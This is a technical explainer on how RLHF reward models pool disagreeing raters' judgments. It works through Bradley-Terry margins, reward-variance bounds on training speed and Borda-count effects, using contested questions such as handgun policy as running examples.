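# Weak reward signals on contested questions and uneven optimization in RLHF

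## How many raters' judgments become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when most people can tell a better answer from a worse one but nobody can write down what makes an answer good. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on web text. Other parts teach the model to answer questions at all, or train it on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. RLHF mostly shapes style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

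The people who judge answers (the raters) have different preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early RLHF projects, even though both used trained labelers. The standard method nevertheless reduces everyone's judgments to a single score for each answer. When raters are evenly split, opposing answers should in theory get almost the same score, which gives training little signal to favor either one. How much this happens depends on how the score is produced.

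### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The model produces two or more responses to a prompt, which is a user's question or request. A rater reads a pair of responses and picks the better one. Developers collect these choices across many prompts and raters.

Developers then train a reward model on the choices. This is usually another copy of the language model, with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. The training data record which response won but not who chose it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, and the instructions are another. In a dataset from the AI company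 Anthropic, some comparisons favor the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but a reward model trained on the mixture gets no label distinguishing the two kinds.

A pooled reward model learns from many raters' comparisons without knowing who made which. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats RLHF as a kind of voting, points out that pooling assumes raters are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a truth they all share.

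In the last step the language model itself goes back into training. It now goes by the name of policy. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Since the scores are only a stand-in for what people value, developers also charge the policy for drifting away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this step. In the form that Xiao and colleagues give, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

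average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy π_ref. The KL coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence, so a large β keeps the policy close to where it began.

The scores themselves rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It ties the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B to the difference between their scores:

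P(A preferred to B) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(A) − r(B)

The difference m is the margin, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of zero gives each response an even chance of being preferred. Lambert notes that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities.

Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. On a single pair one can work out the result by hand. Suppose that a share p of raters picks A and the rest pick B. The average loss is

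L(m) = −p · ln σ(m) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−m)

and its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − p. The loss therefore stops falling exactly where the predicted probability σ(m) equals the observed share p. Solving for the margin gives

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Share of raters preferring A | Odds for A, p/(1−p) | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 51% | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 2.20 |
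| 99% | 99.00 | 4.60 |

The margin grows faster as agreement nears 100%. Raising agreement from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 2.40.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that with more than two responses, the fitted probabilities still match the observed shares if a single set of scores can reproduce all of those shares at once. Often no such set exists. If A beats B with 60% and B beats C with 60%, the margins add up to 0.81, and the formula then requires A to beat C with 69%. But raters may split evenly between A and C, in which case the reward model's scores can only be a compromise. Under ideal conditions, these scores rank responses by their average probability of winning, known as the Borda count.

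Comparisons are sparse, so most pairs have no vote share in the data, and the reward model has to infer one from similar prompts and responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments also reduce the raters' votes to the majority winner before training. The arithmetic above then no longer applies. If five raters split three to two and the dataset records only that A won, the pair looks unanimous, and the loss on it keeps falling however large the margin grows.

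### What an even vote can mean

A consensus prompt is one where nearly all raters prefer the same response. If a model is asked for the boiling point of water at sea level and gives 100 °C in one response and 80 °C in the other, hardly anyone will pick the second. On a contested prompt, raters disagree about which response is better. Examples include the political question "Should the government ban private ownership of handguns?", with one response arguing for a ban and the other against, and the moral question "Is it wrong to eat meat?" Xiao and colleagues give an example involving taste, in which the prompt is "Please suggest a drink" and one response suggests coffee and the other tea.

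Whether a prompt is contested depends on the responses being compared as much as on the topic. If one response makes a clear case for a handgun ban and the other makes a garbled case for the same ban, the prompt is a consensus prompt for that pair. Contested questions can also split raters unevenly. If four in five raters come from one camp, a question that divides the camps completely still yields a reward margin of ln 4, or about 1.39.

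An even vote need not come from a contested prompt. The share p is the average of the raters' individual probabilities of picking A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls this average the pooled win probability, and it can equal one half for very different reasons. Suppose a rater values A above B by an amount d, which is negative if the rater prefers B, and picks A with probability σ(k · d). The number k, called choice sharpness, measures how reliably the rater picks the response they value more.

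Under indifference, d is zero for every rater. The two responses may be paraphrases of each other, and raters pick one only because they have to.

Careless error is the case where k is close to zero. Raters would value A more if they read it properly, but they are tired, or one false sentence sits in the middle of a long response and few of them notice it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure among the things that colour preference labels, and warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. (An error that everyone makes in the same direction is a different matter. It produces a lopsided vote for the wrong response.)

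In a polarized group, half of the raters might have d = 5 and the other half d = −5, with k = 1. Each rater then picks their own side more than 99% of the time, but the average is still 50%.

A 50:50 vote on a pair of responses can arise when every rater answers at random, when raters belong to two fixed and opposite camps, or when every rater would have called a tie if the form had allowed it. The fitted margin is zero in all three cases, and a better reward model could not tell them apart because the data on the pair are the same. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for anonymous forced choices, where each rater must pick one of the two responses and nobody keeps track of who picked what. Such data show only the overall direction of preference.

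Their bounds also show that the causes of a vote are hardest to infer when the margin is small. After a 60:40 vote, lasting disagreement between raters could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.96 on their scale from 0 to 1, and the share of concealed ties or abstentions could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.8, though the two can't both be at the top of their range. After a 99:1 vote, the upper limits drop to about 0.04 and 0.02.

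Asking each rater the same question twice would distinguish polarization from random choice, because members of opposed camps repeat their answers, while a rater who chose at random contradicts the first answer half of the time. Careless and indifferent raters would still look alike unless they were also offered "no preference" as an answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on synthetic data, and their proof assumes that a rater's second answer does not depend on the first. People remember what they clicked, so a rater who chose at random and then repeated the answer for consistency would be mistaken for someone with a firm preference.

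### The claim in three links

The idea that RLHF optimizes unevenly can now be put as a chain:

1. Disagreement among raters shrinks the margins between responses.
2. Small margins weaken training on the prompts where they occur.
3. Training effort therefore goes to consensus prompts.

Disagreement among raters shrinks margins almost by arithmetic, at least for a single pair, a roughly balanced pool of raters, and a dataset that keeps the minority's votes. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, whether disagreement shrinks margins is an empirical question.

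The step from small margins to weak training is less certain, because a margin's effect depends on its size relative to the penalty weight β. Halpern and colleagues give a closed form for the optimal policy, which in this report's notation multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by e^(m/β). If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β = 1, a 51:49 vote among raters leads to a policy that gives A 51% of the time, and a 60:40 vote leads to one that gives it 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the same votes lead to 60% and 98%. Xiao and colleagues consider the extreme case of no penalty, in which the policy gives only A even if just 51% of raters prefer it. A slim majority can therefore have a large effect if the penalty is weak and training reaches its optimum.

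The claim has more support in actual training, which stops well short of that optimum. Pukdee and colleagues cite recent findings that a language model learns more effectively from rewards with high variance, meaning scores that spread widely over the policy's own responses. But some algorithms use per-prompt normalization, which divides out the spread of scores among the responses to each prompt. This could restore much of the training signal lost to a small margin.

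The objective averages over prompts, but some prompts offer larger gains than others. Moving the policy from an even mix of A and B to A alone raises the expected score by half the margin. Before subtracting the KL penalty, that gain is 0.02 after a 51:49 vote and 2.30 after a 99:1 vote, more than a hundred times as much. Answers to contested prompts may still change, because the same network answers every prompt and what it learns on consensus prompts may well affect the others.

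There are three main views of this effect. The first is that RLHF leaves contested questions undertrained. People who hold this view accept every step of the explanation and consider the result a defect. The second is that the pooled score hides what raters want. Its proponents dispute the first step, since a margin near zero may reflect indifference, and a divided pool can still produce a large margin when one camp outnumbers the other. The third is that a weak signal is the right response to disagreement. People who think so can accept the whole explanation but deny that the result is a problem.

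## The view that contested questions are undertrained

Suppose that before RLHF a language model argues for a handgun ban in 70% of its answers to a question about gun control, and against one in the other 30%. Nobody chose those proportions, which come from web text and from the people who wrote the examples of good answers. Raters then split evenly between the two positions, so the reward model gives both the same score. Because neither position earns a higher reward, training doesn't shift the model toward either, and it still argues for a ban in 70% of its answers.

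RLHF is supposed to bring a model closer to what people want, but where people disagree, it may leave the model with whatever stance it already had. A response's stance is its position on a contested question, which can be support, neutral or oppose. This possible failure is probably the best reason for calling weak signals on contested questions a defect.

Exact ties are rare, though. Most of the argument concerns how much a narrow majority, such as 51:49 or 60:40, slows learning.

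### Reward variance and the pull of one prompt

Reward variance is the spread of reward scores over the responses that the current policy would give to one prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt. It also equals half the mean squared margin between two responses sampled independently from the policy. To see why, call the two scores r and r′ and expand the square:

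(r − r′)² = r² + r′² − 2rr′

Averaged over many samples, the right-hand side is twice the mean of r² minus twice the square of the mean of r, which is twice the variance of r. So if the margins between the policy's responses to a prompt are all small, the reward variance on that prompt is small.

Now take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, with margin m in favor of A. The policy gives A with probability q. Two samples differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so the reward variance is q(1 − q)m². The expected reward is r(B) + qm. Training raises it by adjusting the log-odds of A, ln(q/(1 − q)), and the slope of the expected reward with respect to those log-odds is

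gradient = q(1 − q) · m

At q = 1/2 this equals m/4. The KL penalty adds nothing to the gradient at the start, because the policy and the reference policy are still identical.

| Vote | Reward variance at 50:50 | Gradient on the log-odds of A | KL divergence at the optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 60:40 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 90:10 | 1.21 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The 90:10 prompt pushes the policy toward A 55 times as strongly as the 51:49 prompt does. If each prompt had its own log-odds to adjust and there were no KL penalty, the policy would take 55 times as long to reach any given share of A on the 51:49 prompt as on the 90:10 prompt.

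Training for longer doesn't remove the imbalance if there is a penalty. Under the closed form for the optimal policy given earlier, the mean score rises by about Var/β when scores are small compared with β. Var is the reward variance under the reference policy. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then

KL ≈ Var/β² − Var/(2β²) = Var/(2β²)

The first term is the extra reward divided by β, and the second rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Halving a margin therefore cuts the distance the policy ends up moving to a quarter. The approximation is close for the first two rows of the table, but for the 90:10 vote it gives 0.60 instead of the exact 0.37, because a margin of 2.2 isn't small relative to a β of 1. With a smaller β, the policy moves farther in every case.

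### How consensus prompts dominate a run

A training step adds up the gradients from a batch of prompts and applies the sum to a single network. In the two-response example, if half the batch is 51:49 prompts and half is 90:10 prompts, the contested half supplies less than 2% of the total pull.

Developers can't easily correct this with the usual settings, because they choose one learning rate and one β for the whole run. A higher learning rate multiplies every prompt's contribution by the same factor. A lower β lets the policy move further from the reference policy on contested prompts, but also much further on consensus prompts, where it may start exploiting errors in the reward model. A β high enough to prevent that also keeps the policy close to the reference on contested prompts.

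A similar limit applies to real language models, which produce responses of many tokens and have no separate log-odds for each prompt. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected reward gradient from a single prompt can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards for responses to that prompt, raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the response and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper bound on the gradient falls by a factor of 100, however bad the policy's current responses are.

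Adam, the standard optimizer for this kind of training, rescales the combined gradient of a batch, not each prompt's gradient separately, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little compared with the others.

The experiments in the 2023 paper used GPT-2 and T5-base, two small, old models, on the seven text-generation datasets in the GRUE benchmark. In three of the datasets, the starting model's responses to many prompts all received roughly the same low reward. Reinforcement learning changed the reward on those prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a text, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the later change in its mean reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on example answers.

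A model that rarely samples a good answer also has trouble estimating the gradient, which could have caused the slow progress instead of low variance. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on the low-variance inputs, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward on them. On NarrativeQA, raising the learning rate to at least ten times the default lowered the training reward from 0.10 to 0.05 or less. Doing supervised fine-tuning first raised it to 0.54.

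Supervised examples probably wouldn't help in the same way on contested questions. In the GRUE datasets, reward variance was low because the model never produced a good answer, and the examples showed it one. On a contested prompt, the model may already produce answers on both sides, and their rewards are close. Supervised examples could change the model's stance, but they would move it toward the views of whoever wrote them.

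Consensus prompts also dominate less as the policy learns them. Once the policy gives the winning response 99% of the time, q(1 − q) is about 0.01, and even a 99:1 vote produces a gradient of only 0.05. A 60:40 prompt still at its starting point then produces a gradient twice as large. The policy may have reached this point on a question like the boiling point of water before RLHF begins, since a fine-tuned model gets it right almost every time. In a long enough run, the policy could learn the contested prompts too, but as Razin and colleagues note, developers usually run this stage for only a few passes over the data, because the true reward can start to fall with further training.

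### Reward variance and training speed

A small gradient at the start doesn't by itself prove slow training, because the gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues closed this gap in 2025. They showed that when reward variance is low, the higher-order derivatives of the training objective are small too, so the gradient can't suddenly take off. Their main theorem says that the time needed to raise the expected reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least

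constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is taken over all training prompts, using the initial policy. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The theorem applies to both the score the policy trains on and the true reward, with or without a KL penalty. It assumes very small learning steps and exact gradients. The constant in the bound shrinks with the square of the maximum response length, so the bound is too loose to predict how long a real run will take.

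Training can therefore be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. A reward model can rank every response correctly with scores only a thousandth apart. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can make training take arbitrarily long, while a model that gets nearly every ranking wrong, but scores one good response much higher than the rest, can raise the true reward quickly. A pooled reward model that scores the majority's answer slightly higher after a 51:49 vote has ranked the pair correctly by majority rule, but the small difference in scores provides very little training signal.

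The main experiment used a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment so that they could measure the "true" reward at every stage. Prompts and responses came from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, with about 33,000 examples used to train reward models and 8,300 for reinforcement learning. They trained five reward models on different mixes of comparisons, some between the policy's own responses and some between responses already in the dataset. For a sixth, they divided ArmoRM's own scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which left every ranking correct. They then put all the reward models on the same overall scale.

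| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| ArmoRM, the "true" reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated negatively with both. The shrunken ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models did better than training on ArmoRM directly. In longer runs, however, such gains stalled sooner and could reverse.

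The experiments are fairly good evidence that reward variance affects how fast a policy raises whatever score it trains on, but weaker evidence about whether the policy gets better. In three further versions of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, reward variance had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.41 with the rise in the true reward, compared with 0.66 to 0.94 for the score used in training. Each correlation was also calculated from only a handful of reward models.

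Reward variance also depends on the policy. If a reward model gives a high score to one response and the same low score to all the others, a policy that never produces the high-scoring response gets no signal. Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to about 3 billion. One reward model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, produced a variance of 0.56 on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B and 0.32 on Meta's version, which was already trained to follow instructions. The reward model that raised the true reward most also differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance on every policy and raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the highest true reward.

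A small reward margin can stall learning on contested questions, and so can a lack of variety in the policy's responses. A policy that already answers nearly every political question with a neutral overview will seldom produce a response that argues for one side, so it would get little signal to give such responses even if raters strongly preferred them.

### Applying the results to contested prompts

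The theorem is about reward variance averaged over prompts, not disagreement among raters. The argument that RLHF undertrains contested questions combines research on rater disagreement, which explains why pooled scores might barely differ between responses, with research on optimization, which explains why a model learns slowly from such scores. The step from one to the other is an inference.

Averaging over prompts is a serious problem for this inference. Suppose that 10% of the training prompts are contested and have almost no reward variance, while the rest all have the same substantial amount. The average is then 10% lower than it would be without the contested prompts, and the minimum training time rises by less than 4%. The theorem therefore allows fast change on a contested prompt as long as the other prompts, which train the same network, have enough variance.

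Razin and colleagues have a result in which a prompt's reward variance limits progress on that prompt, but it applies to a simplified policy where every response to every prompt has a separate adjustable number, so nothing learned on one prompt carries over to another. The 2023 result is more useful here because it covers real language models and bounds the gradient from each prompt separately. It supports the claim that a prompt with little reward variance contributes little to training, but it doesn't establish whether the answers to that prompt stay the same.

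The experiment with the shrunken ArmoRM comes close to a direct test, because half of the prompts had nearly flat rewards and the other half had normal ones. However, the reported rewards are averages over all the prompts. Average progress would be slower if the policy learned nothing from the flat half, but the average doesn't show how much the policy improved on those prompts by learning from the others.

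Disagreement among raters also complicates this view. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives each type of user a separate reward function and averages their choice probabilities to get the population's preferences. It notes that a family of reward models that can fit every individual may still be unable to fit the population, so the reward margin on a contested pair may differ from the one that the vote implies. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares the score differences of trained reward models at different levels of rater agreement, which is the kind of evidence needed to link disagreement to reward margins.

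Disagreement flattens the reward only when the conflicting judgments are averaged. Many developers now use a language model as the judge, and an inconsistent judge can increase the spread of rewards instead. In *ODRPO* (2026), a judge from the Qwen3 family repeatedly scored the same sets of responses to 1,000 prompts. Its median agreement with itself (where 1 means identical rankings every time) was 0.61, well below the paper's 0.9 threshold for stable training. If such a judge scores each response only once, the rewards will vary widely even when the responses are equally good, and much of that variance will be noise.

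Some developers produce the flat signal on purpose. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two AI judges to rate each response. When their ratings differ by more than a set threshold, it replaces the response's reward with the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The response's advantage, which determines how much training reinforces or discourages it, is then zero, so the response contributes no gradient.

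Other researchers worry that RLHF does too much on contested questions. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), reinforcement learning on a single pooled score amplifies majority views and makes responses less diverse, a problem known as preference collapse. Halpern and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can narrow a policy's behavior even when the reward supports a broader range. This worry is compatible with the view that contested questions are undertrained, because a 60:40 majority gives a weak signal that always favors the same side, so training can be slow and still end in preference collapse.

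### Flat in stance, steep in quality

Unlike the responses in the two-response example, real responses to a contested prompt differ in clarity and factual accuracy as well as stance. Raters who disagree about handguns may well agree that an answer with invented crime statistics is worse than one with real figures.

Reward variance on such a prompt has two parts. If a share q of the policy's responses argue for a ban and the rest argue against one, then

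reward variance = q(1 − q) · m² + average variance within each side

Here m is the difference between the two sides' average scores. Suppose that the policy takes each side half the time, that m is 0.04, and that scores within each side have a standard deviation of 1 because the responses vary in quality. Total reward variance is then 1.0004, of which stance accounts for 0.04% and quality for the rest. By Razin and colleagues' measure, this prompt would train about as well as many consensus prompts. The policy could learn a lot from it about writing clear and accurate answers, and only its stance would be undertrained.

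Differences in quality also make a small stance margin harder to learn from. When the policy samples one response from each side, the gap between their scores averages 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The random error in the average falls to the size of the margin only after roughly 1,250 such pairs, compared with one pair for the margin from a 90:10 vote.

But quality can also move the stance. The gradient on the log-odds of arguing for a ban is q(1 − q)m, and m includes any average difference in quality between the two sides. If the policy writes better arguments for a ban than against one, perhaps because it saw better ones in its training data, the arguments for a ban will score higher even though raters are evenly split on the issue. A quality gap of 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.125, more than twelve times the gradient from a 51:49 vote. Training would then shift the policy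 towards a ban because it argues that side better.

How far this happens depends on how raters choose. People with firm views may pick their own side however badly it is argued. In the earlier example of a polarized group, where half of the raters favor A by 5 and half favor B by 5, adding 0.5 to everyone's value for A because it is better written raises its share of the vote from 50% to only 50.3%. Between two responses on the same side, the same improvement would raise the better one's share from 50% to 62%. A single score per response can't reproduce both results, so the reward model's scores must be a compromise, and the size of the pull on stance depends on which kind of comparison is more common in the data.

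Measuring total reward variance on political prompts therefore can't confirm that the policy's stances are undertrained. Confirming this would require comparing the rewards for pairs of responses that argue opposite sides equally well, and separately checking whether the policy argues both sides equally well in its own responses.

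## The view that the pooled score hides what raters want

Raters may have a preference as a group even when the margin on a contested prompt is near zero, and RLHF may then do worse than leave the policy where it was. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a vote records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much, and a pooled reward model adds up the votes of people who hardly care and people who care a great deal. Two answers can therefore get equal scores even though one would leave raters much better off on average. A large margin can also favor an answer that does more harm than good.

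The argument depends on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but that the reward model can't see. On contested questions this is mostly the rater's identity, but it can also be momentary carelessness, or the day of the week if raters' preferences change with it. Response a has a utility u(a, z) in hidden context z, but the reward model must give it a single score whatever z is. Training therefore has to combine the utilities for different values of z, usually without anyone having decided how.

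A pooled score fitted to raters' comparisons differs from the average of their utilities. If raters could report their utilities as numbers, fitting scores to them by least squares would produce that average.

### Why training ranks responses by Borda count

A response's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another response. The name comes from an election rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training scores response A above response B exactly when A has the higher Borda count. They assume unlimited comparisons, uniformly sampled pairs, and that training can set each response's score freely.

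For a single pair, the slope of the loss was σ(m) − p, the fitted win rate minus the observed one. With more responses, A's score enters the loss through every pair that contains A, so the slope becomes a sum over A's opponents:

slope for r(A) = Σ over C of [σ(r(A) − r(C)) − P(A preferred to C)]

Without an extra penalty on the scores, training reaches its optimum where this slope is zero for every response. A's fitted win rates then add up to the same total as its observed win rates, so its average fitted win rate equals its Borda count. The reward model can be wrong about A against B and about A against C, as long as the errors cancel. According to Halpern and colleagues, this identity appears in Zermelo's work, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

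Let f(t) be the average win rate that the formula gives a response with score t against the whole set of responses, counting a response compared with itself as a tie. This average always rises with t, and the Borda count of A is f(r(A)), so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count, including ties. If every response has a Borda count of one half, they all receive the same reward.

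Responses can get the same pooled score even when a clear majority of raters prefers one response in every pair. Suppose A beats B by 70:30, B beats C by 70:30, and C beats A by 70:30. Each response wins half of its comparisons overall, so all three get the same score.

The theorem determines the order of the scores but not the size of the margins between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the order stays the same when developers add a penalty on large scores, a common way to keep a model from overfitting. A heavy enough penalty can make every margin arbitrarily small without changing that order, so the theorem alone can't show that margins on contested prompts are small.

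### A compromise that earns no reward

Suppose half of the raters want a handgun ban (camp 1) and half oppose one (camp 2). The model can argue for a ban, argue against it, or give a neutral overview. Each camp likes its own side's answer best but likes the neutral answer nearly as much.

| | Supporting answer | Neutral answer | Opposing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to camp 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
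| Value to camp 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The neutral answer clearly has the highest average utility. But if raters never make mistakes, camp 1 always picks the supporting answer over the neutral one and camp 2 always does the opposite, so the vote splits evenly. The other two pairs of answers also split evenly, so every Borda count is one half and the reward is flat. The same thing happens whenever two equal camps rank the responses in exactly opposite orders, whatever values lie behind the rankings.

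When raters sometimes make mistakes, the vote shares depend on how strongly each camp prefers one answer to another. If raters choose with sharpness k, a member of camp 1 picks the neutral answer over the supporting one with probability σ(−0.2k), and a member of camp 2 does so with probability σ(0.8k). The neutral answer's share of the vote is the average of these two probabilities. The two partisan answers still tie with each other, so a single set of scores fits all three votes exactly.

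| Choice sharpness | Vote for neutral over a partisan answer | Margin | Margin divided by k | Neutral share of the optimal policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 57.0% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 89% |
| k = 5 | 62.5% | 0.51 | 0.10 | 99% |
| k = 20 | 50.9% | 0.036 | 0.002 | 42% |
| No errors | 50% | 0 | 0 | 33% |

For a single rater, the margin would be k times the difference in utility, so dividing by k puts it back on the utility scale, where the true average gap is 0.3. The last column assumes that the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time.

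At k = 1 the margin is close to the truth. Raters with a weak preference pick against it almost half the time, and raters with a strong preference do so much less often, so the vote shares reflect how strong the preferences are. As k rises and raters become more consistent, weak preferences lead to nearly certain choices, just as strong ones do. At k = 20, members of camp 1 pick the neutral answer over their own side's only 1.8% of the time, and the neutral answer's entire lead comes from those few choices. If every rater had instead valued the neutral answer 0.3 above a partisan one, the margin at k = 20 would have been 6.

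The neutral answer's margin depends a lot on how consistent real raters are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) illustrates its results with a rater who picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, which implies k ≈ 4.6. At that value the neutral answer still has a margin of 0.53, so the reward is far from flat. But this assumes that people make mistakes more often when they care less. The formula implies that the same rater would pick the neutral answer over their own side's 28% of the time. Someone with firm views on guns might do so much less often, which would make the margin smaller.

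The example's result could also easily shift the other way. If each camp valued its own side's answer at 0.79 instead of 1, every error-free rater would pick the neutral answer, and its margin would grow without limit. Small changes in narrow preferences can thus affect the score more than large differences in strong ones.

The pooled score also depends on the other responses in the comparison set. Suppose the set gains a badly written answer for each side, which its own camp values at 0.6, below the neutral answer. All raters prefer the neutral answer to both of these. With error-free choices, the neutral answer's Borda count rises to 0.7, compared with 0.6 for each well-written partisan answer. The fitted margin between the neutral answer and either well-written partisan answer is 0.50, although raters still split 50:50 when they compare the two directly.

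This fits Halpern and colleagues' more general observation that Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones. Critics complain that the rule therefore rewards blandness. Whether a neutral answer benefits on a given prompt depends partly on which alternatives the developers sampled. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-duplicates of one response can change the scores of the others.

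### Mild majorities and strong minorities

A divided pool can also produce a large margin in the wrong direction. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help US high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for low-income students. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which hurts the students who need the money much more than it helps the majority.

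To put numbers on this, suppose that 80% of customers are high-income, that the information costs each of them 0.05 in utility, and that it is worth 1 to each of the others. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.16. With error-free choices the vote is nevertheless 80:20 against it, which gives a margin of 1.39 for leaving it out. The reward variance on this prompt would be substantial, and by the standards of the previous section the policy would learn quickly. It would learn the wrong thing. (Here too, noise would help. With k = 4.6, high-income customers would pick almost at random, and 55% of the votes would favor mentioning the grant.)

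A short identity explains why Borda count gives so little weight to strong preferences. The Borda count averages over raters and over opposing responses, and the order of averaging makes no difference. If one averages over opponents first, each rater contributes the share of responses that he or she likes less than a, with ties counting half:

Borda(a) = average over raters of F_z(u(a, z))

F_z is the cumulative distribution of the utilities that a rater with hidden context z assigns to the responses. Average utility is the same formula without F_z. In the handgun example, camp 1 contributes 5/6 for the supporting answer, 1/2 for the neutral one and 1/6 for the opposing one. If camp 1 valued the supporting answer at 100 instead of 1, it would still contribute 5/6.

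When a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, F_z is S-shaped and flattens at both ends. Moving a response from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises that rater's contribution by 0.34, while moving it from two to three standard deviations above adds only 0.02.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way if raters' deviations from each response's average utility are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each one. Random misreading would roughly meet these conditions, but political disagreement doesn't. Someone who likes the supporting answer more than average tends to like the opposing answer less, so the deviations aren't independent. Their spread also differs between responses. In the handgun example, utilities for the partisan answers lie 0.5 above or below the average,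 while those for the neutral answer don't vary.

One might suspect that the two rankings part only when the majority prefers the worse response. A counterexample with three responses rules this out.

| | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

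The raters who value B at 1 are among those who value A at 0. Response A beats both B and C by 60:40, and B beats C by 90:10. The majority agrees with the average on every pair, but B's large margin over C lifts it to the top of the fitted scores, about 0.15 above A. The vote between A and B alone would have put A ahead by 0.41.

Halpern and colleagues point out that training only on the majority winner of each pair replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. This change would correctly put A first in the three-response example, but it would make the result worse in the Pell Grant example, since the data would then show unanimous opposition to mentioning the grant.

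Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small simulation. They numbered the responses from 0 to 1 and set each response's utility equal to its number, except that responses above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half of the raters and nothing to the rest. Average utility rose smoothly across the whole range, but Borda count dropped from about 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, where disagreement began, and the learned scores followed it closely. In this case, disagreement did more than shrink the margins, because it lowered the scores of the divisive responses below those of responses with lower average utility.

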